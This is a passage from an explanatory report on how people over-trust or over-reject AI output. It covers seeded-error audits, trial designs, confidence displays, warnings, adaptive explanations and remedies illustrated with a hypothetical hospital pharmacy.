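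The best criterion also changes when the system changes. The table is based on the assumptions that *d′* is 1.8 and that accepting a wrong output is 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

| System's error rate | Best *c* |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 30% | −0.4 |

If a user's *c* falls from 0.4 to −0.4 after the error rate has risen from 10% to 30%, the user's distrust is justified. If the error rate is still 10% and the consequences of mistakes haven't changed, the same fall is over-rejection. A rise to 1.3 is sensible if the error rate has fallen to 2%, but too lenient if it hasn't. The deployer therefore has to measure the error rate again each time *c* shifts, rather than rely on the launch figure.

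People may disagree about whether rejecting too much AI output does more harm than rejecting too little. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on them too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against this tendency could make people discount AI output too heavily. But they add that too much correction may serve oversight's purpose of reducing risk better than too little. This is reasonable when rejecting an output only leads to a second look, but less so when it leaves a patient untreated.

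### Seeded errors

When errors are rare, an audit takes a long time to find enough of them. If one agent request in 500 is harmful, a deployer would have to examine about 50,000 requests to find 100 harmful ones. Seeded errors, which are known, harmless errors placed in the workflow, are a faster way to measure whether users catch errors.

For years, airport X-ray machines have added stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and recorded whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. Officers who did better were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure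 how well people catch real ones, though searching an X-ray image is a different skill from checking a legal summary.

Output seeded with a deliberate error must never reach a patient, customer or live system, even if the user approves it. The software should hold the output until the user has decided, then show the correct version whether or not they noticed the error, since that is what the test measures. In airport screening, an officer who spots a threat added as a test has to inspect the same bag again without it.

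Seeded errors should match the AI's real mistakes in type and difficulty. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 test images, and the results imply that 34% of such images looked artificial in some way or showed an unlikely scenario. The share was 8% when the threat appeared in a bag but 65% when it was among loose items in a tray. If seeded errors look odd, staff may learn to look for the oddity instead of the threat.

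Asking an AI to make the mistakes may not work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a commercial test of AI skills whose developers told a model to state a falsehood. The model refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the intended error. The developers now use code to insert errors after the model replies, copying common faults such as omissions and unsupported additions. They also advise including true but surprising statements to see whether people leave correct content alone. The airport system can't measure this because it records only hits and misses.

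The airport's officers know that the system monitors them, and when they report a threat they learn at once whether it was a test. This seems a good model, because staff know that tests happen and what the results are for, but not when the next one will come. Testing people secretly and then disciplining them would be unfair, and might lead them to treat every odd output as a trap. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. An organisation would be wise to agree on the rules with staff first.

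Seeding makes users see errors more often. If one request in 500 is harmful and the deployer adds one seeded request per 100, harmful-looking requests become about six times as common. The airport aimed to add threats to 2.9% of images, far more than the share of bags that contain a real bomb or gun. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, so users may be more alert during the test than without it, and the catch rate may not hold after seeding stops.

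The test needs enough seeded errors to distinguish a real change in a user's catch rate from chance. If a user catches a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For someone who catches 70% of 20, that is about ten percentage points, so their true catch rate could easily be between 50% and 90%, and a fall from 70% to 50% between two sets of 20 could be chance. With 100 seeded errors, the standard error falls to about 4.6 points.

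Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests weren't too easy. At that level, 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the results have consequences for individuals. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. Most deployers will collect too few tests to judge individuals fairly, but they can combine results to see whether a whole department is changing.

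### When earlier cases affect later ones

To find out whether an AI helps, a hospital might show its advice to a doctor for a random half of patients. This works well if each decision is independent. But bad advice in the morning may make the doctor distrust good advice in the afternoon, an effect called carry-over. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes in behaviour.

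They show the problem with simple models of how users change, including one that they call alert fatigue. In this model, the chance that a user's decision agrees with the AI's advice is

*q* + *a* + *bS*,

where *q* is the chance of agreement without seeing the advice, *a* is the immediate effect of seeing it, *b* is negative, and *S* is a running average of how often the user has recently seen wrong advice. Because agreement falls only after users see errors, the model comes closer to what this report calls over-rejection than to desensitisation.

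Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, *q* is 60%, *a* is 20 points and *b* is −0.8. These are illustrative figures.

| | Average *S* | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 60% | 55% |
| First case with advice | 0 | 80% | 65% |
| Long run, advice on a random half of cases | 12.5% | 70% | 60% |
| Long run, advice on every case | 25% | 60% | 55% |

A long trial that gave AI advice on half of the cases would show a benefit of five percentage points. If the hospital then used the AI for every case, doctors would see twice as many errors and the benefit would disappear. This example assumes a stronger reaction to errors than any that Wang and Baiocchi simulated. With their strongest (*b* = −0.2), the trial would overstate the benefit by 1.25 points.

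They recommend a design called a stepped double wedge. Some users have the AI throughout the trial, some never have it, some start at different times and some lose it at different times. At any point, researchers can then make three comparisons:

- New users and people who have never had the AI, which shows its immediate effect.
- Long-term users and new users, which shows the effect of repeated exposure.
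- People who have just lost the AI and people who never had it, which shows whether using it has changed their own skill.

The overall effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the effect of repeated exposure, so a trial may find no overall benefit because an early benefit wore off. Wang and Baiocchi note that such a decline could mean users came to rely on the AI too much or began to ignore it, and suggest interviews to find out which. Recording the four outcomes (right and wrong outputs, each accepted or rejected) would also help, since users who ignore the AI reject more right outputs and users who over-rely on it accept more wrong ones.

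In the simulations of alert fatigue, the design estimated the overall effect more accurately than randomising each case only when decision-makers reacted strongly to errors and the trial had more than about 5,800 of them. A small hospital would do better to randomise each doctor to either always or never have the AI. This avoids the problem in the table, but it can't separate the immediate effect from the effect of exposure. If doctors influence one another's opinion of the AI, the trial may have to randomise whole departments or hospitals.

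### Comparing trust with actual performance

Ventura and colleagues' study of skin-lesion assessments shows how to compare trust with a system's real performance, and how hard the results can be to interpret. The researchers published their plan in advance. Each of the 418 participants saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI's accuracy differed between sets. For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the AI's prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers then compared these ratings with measures of the AI's performance, including the share of correct predictions in the cases each person saw.

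Trust averaged 70 out of 100, which was not measurably different from the share of correct predictions people had seen. Ventura and colleagues warn that the match may be a coincidence. Even a real match would not show that people could recognise the AI's errors. Someone who rates their trust in every prediction at 70, when 70% of them are correct, is perfectly calibrated on average without distinguishing the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

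The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in people's trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the larger figure could also arise if people barely noticed. The gap would differ between sets even if people gave them all similar ratings, because the AI's performance differed. The 6.4% is the better guide to how much people responded, and it suggests that they responded only a little.

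The study also varied what people learned about the AI beforehand. Seeing good and bad examples of its predictions did not reliably change their calibration. Some people saw that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's prediction. This affected their ratings of individual cases, but only by some measures of performance.

The lack of improvement over the 15 cases is weak evidence that people don't learn, because the researchers' statistical model of how calibration changed from case to case didn't give reliable results. The three ratings were also so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. And since participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, the study measured the calibration of their trust but not of their reliance. A deployer repeating the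 study could ask participants to accept or reject each prediction and calculate *d′* and *c* from their decisions, but only for groups of users, because 15 cases are far too few to measure one person.

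## Choosing remedies and what trials of them found

A remedy works only if it addresses the reason people are misjudging the system. Someone who ignores alerts because most of them are false needs better alerts, not a reminder to pay attention. Many trials measure whether people use or trust an AI more, but raising use is not the same as improving calibration. If people accept more right output and also more wrong output, they have become more willing to accept output (a higher *c*) without getting better at spotting errors (*d′*).

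### Too many false or routine interruptions

The obvious remedy, a stricter threshold, cut alerts by 69% in the earlier screening example but raised the number of missed problems from 10 to 20. A hospital that reported only the drop in alerts would count the change as a success.

A trial of alert reduction should therefore also report how many real problems went unflagged, and it needs enough real problems to estimate that share usefully. If none of *n* real problems is newly missed, the true share missed could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Of the 11,745 alarms that researchers filmed at the children's hospital, only 50 were actionable. If the hospital had removed alarms and missed none of those 50, the true share missed could still have been as high as about 6%. Ruling out a share above 1% takes about 300 real problems, which may require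 several months of data or several hospitals.

Graded alerts avoid some of the trade-off. Suppose the screening system used both thresholds, with a red alert above the stricter one and an amber alert between the two. Staff would get 179 red alerts, 80 of them true (45%), and 406 amber alerts, ten of them true (2.5%). A team with time to check 240 alerts could cover all the red ones and 61 amber ones, and would find about 81 problems. If all 585 alerts looked the same, it would find about 37.

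Staff may learn to ignore amber alerts altogether. This is reasonable if finding a problem is worth less than the effort of about 41 checks, but then the deployer should remove the alerts. If the problems are serious enough to justify the checks, someone needs time to do them.

Deployers can also remove repeated alerts. In the New York health records, clinicians who had overridden a reminder usually overrode its repeats too, so removing them would have changed few decisions. Silencing an alert for a fixed period is riskier because it can hide useful later alerts, as it did in the sepsis simulation. Silencing it only until the patient's risk score rises or a new test result arrives is probably safer.

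For AI agents, an automated check can handle routine actions and leave the rest to the user. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, such a check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. Suppose that an agent proposes 50 actions a day, that one in 500 is harmful, and that the check also stops 1% of harmless actions. If the user sees only what the check stops, the results over ten working days are:

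| | User reviews everything | User reviews what the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | about 6 |
| Share of prompts that are harmful | 0.2% | 15% |
| Harmful actions the user never sees | 0 | 0.11 |

To do equally well, a user who caught 17% of harmful requests before would need to catch only 19% of those the check stops. That seems likely, because the prompts are now rare and often worth reading. This assumes that the check stops only 1% of harmless actions. If it stopped 10%, it would produce about 51 prompts, fewer than 2% of them harmful.

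The arrangement can backfire if users stop watching the agent because they believe the check catches everything. In this example, a harmful action gets past the check about once every 90 working days, and the system doesn't ask anyone about it. The check may also do worse on harmful actions that look ordinary than on obviously dangerous commands. A deployer can limit the damage by asking the user about actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending money, even when the check approves them, but this works only if the list of such actions stays short.

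### Users can't tell which outputs to doubt

Many systems can give a confidence estimate with each answer. These estimates should help users decide which answers to check more carefully, provided that they are lower when the answer is wrong.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence label is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, people saw advice from a scripted AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Its confidence label fit the accuracy of its advice on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong) and was misleading on seven (high when wrong, low when right).

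| | Label matched | Label misled |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Index of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Rated usefulness of the advice, from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

On both indices, a value above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. Misleading labels made both mistakes more common, but they increased the rejection of right advice more. Showing low confidence in right answers may therefore do more harm than showing high confidence in wrong ones, at least when users know as little as these did. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% of the puzzles right.

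Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but the labels separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which calibration does not require. Calibration normally means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An AI that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is calibrated, yet its confidence does not help users decide which answers to doubt. No real system separates right from wrong perfectly, so the 20-point gain is an upper limit. The two columns also come from different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

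User feedback is a poor test of such a display because it mostly reflects how confident the AI sounds. People rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice at 1.87, a difference five times as large as the one between matching and misleading labels.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a real model and compared confidence scores with a statement of where the AI is strong or weak. The 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. To describe its weaknesses, the researchers trained a second model to group people by how often the first model was wrong about them. Participants then saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

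The researchers also chose the AI's eight errors so that the display gave a warning (a figure below 80%) for four of them and false reassurance for the other four. The last three columns show the odds of following the AI (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) relative to people who saw only its advice.

| What people saw | Correct decisions | Odds, AI right | Odds, AI wrong with a warning | Odds, AI wrong with reassurance |
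|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advice, and that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (unclear) | 1.3 (unclear) |
| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Advice and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%. People who saw only its advice scored slightly below that. People with either display scored slightly above it, which is encouraging because it is rare in this field. They gained by following right advice more often. The displays did not measurably reduce how often people followed wrong advice overall, since people followed fewer of the errors that came with a warning but more of those that came with reassurance, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

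The researchers chose the balance between the two kinds of error. If most of a system's errors are confident ones, the same display would make people accept more wrong output. Before turning on the display, a deployer should check how many of a sample of known errors the system made with high confidence. Behzad and colleagues suggest that the statement about similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence did, but the differences between those two groups could be due to chance. The statement may still be the better choice when a system's confidence is useless, since the statement relies on a record of past errors.

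Inaccurate confidence scores are less dangerous when users get feedback, because people can learn to discount an overconfident AI, as they did in Li and Steyvers' experiment. Where feedback is slow or absent, the deployer has to correct the scores before users see them.

### Warnings about error

Warning users that the AI makes mistakes is the easiest remedy to implement for those who accept too much of its output. Two recent sets of experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether it works.

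Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether images of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong about all ten of one type, which had a 60 to 40 split in a particular direction. People then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

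| Experiment | Message beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
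| | None | 35% | 24% |
| | Same warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second column of errors shows the more unusual finding, that people kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the AI was gone. Over-reliance can therefore damage a user's own judgement as well as individual decisions.

The evidence that warnings prevent this is mixed. In Experiment 2, warned participants clearly made fewer errors. In Experiment 1, the only clear difference was in the second half of the AI's advice, between participants told "20% wrong" and those told nothing. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, which is sensible and takes no extra effort, but the gap between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. In Experiment 3, the same warning as in Experiment 2 made almost no difference while the AI was on. The paper counts the result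 after the AI was turned off as a success because warned participants did not do measurably worse than people who had never had the AI, while unwarned participants did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not measurably differ.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports that a stronger message worked less well. At Paderborn University in Germany and online, 131 people classified 216 images, either as real or AI-generated or as one of two types of abstract shape. They repeated the task on another day with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and returned to 90%. All participants were told that the AI could make errors, and half were also told to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

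The advice raised *d′* by 0.85 for people told to be cautious and by 0.89 for the others. This difference is small enough to be chance, and the cautious group did better in one of the four versions of the experiment, though the paper's abstract describes the overall result as worse performance. The evidence is clearer that the cautious group gained 0.13 less from right advice without being measurably better protected from wrong advice.

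The two tasks may explain the different results. Vicente and Matute's participants could check the AI by looking at the image, since people without the AI misclassified only 4% of the difficult type. If a warning prompted a second look, they would usually find the right answer. The warning also did no harm, because people could classify the other images correctly whatever the AI advised. In the Paderborn experiments, looking again often didn't help. While the AI was right 90% of the time, people using it reached a *d′* of about 2.0, or roughly 84% correct, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice. Telling such people to trust their intuition encourages them to reject right answers.

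The comparison groups differed too. Vicente and Matute compared a warning with no warning, while the Paderborn control group had already heard that errors could occur, so a second warning may have added little. Vicente and Matute's AI always failed on the same type of image, so an alert user could find a pattern, whereas the Paderborn errors were random.

Timing may also matter. Both teams gave their warning once, at the start. The Paderborn paper cites a study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance, but users may well stop noticing a permanent disclaimer within weeks.

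A warning is therefore most likely to help when users can check the output and have time to do so. Otherwise, it will probably have no effect or make them reject more correct output. It should also specify what to check. A pharmacist can act on "This system often misses interactions with herbal medicines" but not on "AI can make mistakes."

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article mentions over-reliance but not the rejection of good output. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it,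 to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a deployer should check which date applies to its system.

An organisation might try to meet the awareness requirement with a line of text on the screen, but awareness alone did little for people in Vicente and Matute's first experiment. Those who received no message followed the AI's wrong advice more than any other group, although they had noticed its errors. They guessed afterwards that 22% of its advice had been wrong, and the true figure was 17%.

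### Help that adapts to the user's trust

A message sent to everyone will reach some people who trust the AI too much and others who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried varying the help each user got according to how much that user trusted the AI at that moment.

Their participants worked through 30 problems. For each, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Some were doctors making diagnoses from lists of symptoms, and others were members of the public answering science questions. The researchers looked at cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

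Without any special help, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures compare different moments among 20 doctors, so they don't show that changing someone's trust would have the same effect. Doctors who are generally trusting may also be less sure of their own diagnoses. But the figures suggest that lowering everyone's trust would be a poor remedy, because doctors would accept fewer wrong diagnoses but reject more right ones.

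Srinivasan and Thomason tested three kinds of help:

- When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. People then rejected less right advice, and their decisions improved in both tasks.
- When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. People then accepted less wrong advice.
- When trust was above 8, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. In the science task, this also reduced over-reliance.

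A fourth remedy didn't improve people's decisions. When trust was low, some people saw a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, though it wasn't. People who saw the AI's reasons also had to wait, for 15 seconds, so this result suggests that the wait alone doesn't explain why seeing the reasons helped.

The researchers then repeated the science task with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group.

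| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These improvements are large, and they reduce both mistakes, which few remedies do. They may be somewhat overstated, because the help changes people's later trust, and so which people and problems end up in the low-trust and high-trust rows. As a result, the two columns don't compare quite the same situations, even though the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

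Always giving explanations worked less well. Doctors who always saw the AI's reasons made worse decisions than those who never did. In one version of the science task, constant explanations made people with low trust reject more correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many bad ones and stop believing the explanations. Deployers who add an explanation to every output to improve calibration may therefore worsen it.

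The method's main practical weakness is that it requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI, and few people at work will rate their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the interaction, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with participants' ratings (about 0.5) and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which gave their trust some basis in fact.

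A more basic objection is that the help responds to high or low trust, whether or not that trust is mistaken. If an AI is bad at a task and the user has correctly noticed, giving the user persuasive reasons to trust it will undermine a sound judgement. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be fine when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest, for future work, comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability. Until someone has tested that, a deployer could start with the less risky half of the remedy, which is to ask very trusting users to wait ten seconds before an important decision. The wait does little harm if their trust is justified.

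### Users have left after a failure

People who stop using an AI after seeing it fail often do so because they feel they can't intervene when it goes wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes four experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that tested letting people adjust the output. In the first three, people could use a statistical model's forecasts or make their own, and they earned more if their forecasts were more accurate. They knew how far off the model's forecasts were on average.

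| Experiment | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could adjust every forecast slightly | Chose it when they could change half the forecasts freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people, students' test scores) | 32% | 76% | 73% |
| 2 (1,040 people, airline passengers) | 47% | 75% | 77% |
| 3 (816 people, students' test scores) | 47% | 68–71% | not tested |

The amount of control people had over the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model. In Experiment 3, 71% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 68% did when the limit was two. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by five percentiles when the limit was ten and by 1.3 when it was two.

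Accuracy usually improved too, because more people used the model and it forecast better than most of them. The exception was the group in Experiment 2 that could change half the forecasts without limit. In that group 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of the group with no control, but their forecasts were no more accurate, partly because they made large changes that worsened the model's forecasts. A deployer who measured only adoption would have judged the two kinds of control equally successful.

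None of these people had watched the model fail before choosing. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing people who had. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts using the model, with no adjustments, limited adjustments or unlimited ones. They then learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts kept more confidence in the model after it erred and were more willing to continue using it. Limited adjustments also gave better results over time than unlimited ones. This is good evidence that some control can keep people from giving up on a model, but weaker evidence that it will bring back people who have already stopped using one, since the experiment included no such people.

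The remedy would presumably increase reliance on a bad model just as much, which would do harm. Tight limits on what users can change also suit forecasts better than other kinds of output. Someone who can change a predicted exam score by only two percentiles loses little if the model is slightly wrong, but a doctor who can change a recommended dose by only 2% can't correct a tenfold error. Where a single error can be severe, users should be free to override the output entirely. Instead of limiting changes, the deployer should ask users to record a reason for large ones, then check later whether those changes were improvements.

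People may also stop using an AI because they think it can't learn from its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tried to correct that belief by showing performance figures that improved over time or by giving the algorithm a name that suggested learning. They report that such evidence of learning increased people's trust, and their willingness to choose an algorithm over a human when the choice had real consequences. They cite an earlier experiment in which people forecasting calls to a call centre relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve.

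If a system's error rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, showing the figures to users who remember the old rate makes their trust more accurate. A new name, by contrast, raises trust whether or not the system has changed. It can also mislead users, because many AI models don't change between updates, however often users correct them. Someone who believes the system learned from yesterday's correction may stop checking for that error.

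The same test applies to an apology, which may restore goodwill but doesn't help the user judge whether the next output will be right. It is more useful to explain what caused the error, which other outputs it affected and what has changed since. That explanation may rightly lower trust in some uses while restoring it in others.

### Choosing remedies for a hospital pharmacy

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy handles 2,000 prescriptions a day, about 20 of which contain a serious mistake. An AI system flags suspicious prescriptions and suggests doses. Three months after launch, an audit finds three problems.

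Pharmacists act on only half of the true flags, probably because 99 of the system's 117 daily flags are false. The pharmacy could split the flags into about 36 red ones a day, 16 of them true, and 81 amber ones, two of them true. At three minutes a check, the red flags would take the whole staff a combined total of under two hours a day. The amber flags would take about four hours, or two hours for each mistake found. That is worth it for an error that could kill someone, so a pharmacist with no other duties at the time should check the amber flags before the medicines leave the building.

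Pharmacists also accept half of the wrong doses that the system suggests for children. Its confidence is just as high for those errors as for its right answers, so a confidence score would make things worse. But a pharmacist can work out a child's dose from the child's weight, so this is a good place for a specific warning. The screen could show the system's measured error rate for children's doses, with a reminder to check the weight.

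The third problem is that pharmacists reject too many of the system's right suggestions for adults' doses. The rate has risen from 10% to 30% since one widely discussed case in which the system confused milligrams with micrograms. They also reject more of the wrong suggestions, and their *d′* hasn't changed. The supplier has fixed the fault, and an audit confirms that the error rate is no higher than at launch. The pharmacy should explain the fault, show the error rates before and after the repair, and let pharmacists edit suggestions as well as accept or reject them. A general instruction to be sceptical, meant to solve the problem with children's doses, would make this one worse.

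| Remedy | It has failed if |
|---|---|
| Red and amber flags | Staff still act on only about half of the true red flags, or more serious mistakes reach patients than before |
| Specific warning for children's doses | Staff catch no more seeded errors than before, or reject clearly more right doses |
| Explanation, error record and editing for adults' doses | Staff still reject about 30% of right doses, or accept more wrong ones than they did before the incident |

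For the children's doses, 100 seeded errors before the change and 100 after it, spread across the department, would be enough to show a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, but a rise to 55% could easily be chance. For the adults' doses, staff will accept some more wrong suggestions as they become less strict, which is not in itself a failure. The right comparison is with the level before the incident, which shows whether staff have returned to their earlier standard or become less strict than they were then.

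The pharmacy should introduce the three changes at different times, and in some teams before others. If it made them all in the same week and the number of serious mistakes fell, it wouldn't know which change to keep. It should also repeat the measurements after a few months, because staff may stop reading a warning that worked at first.
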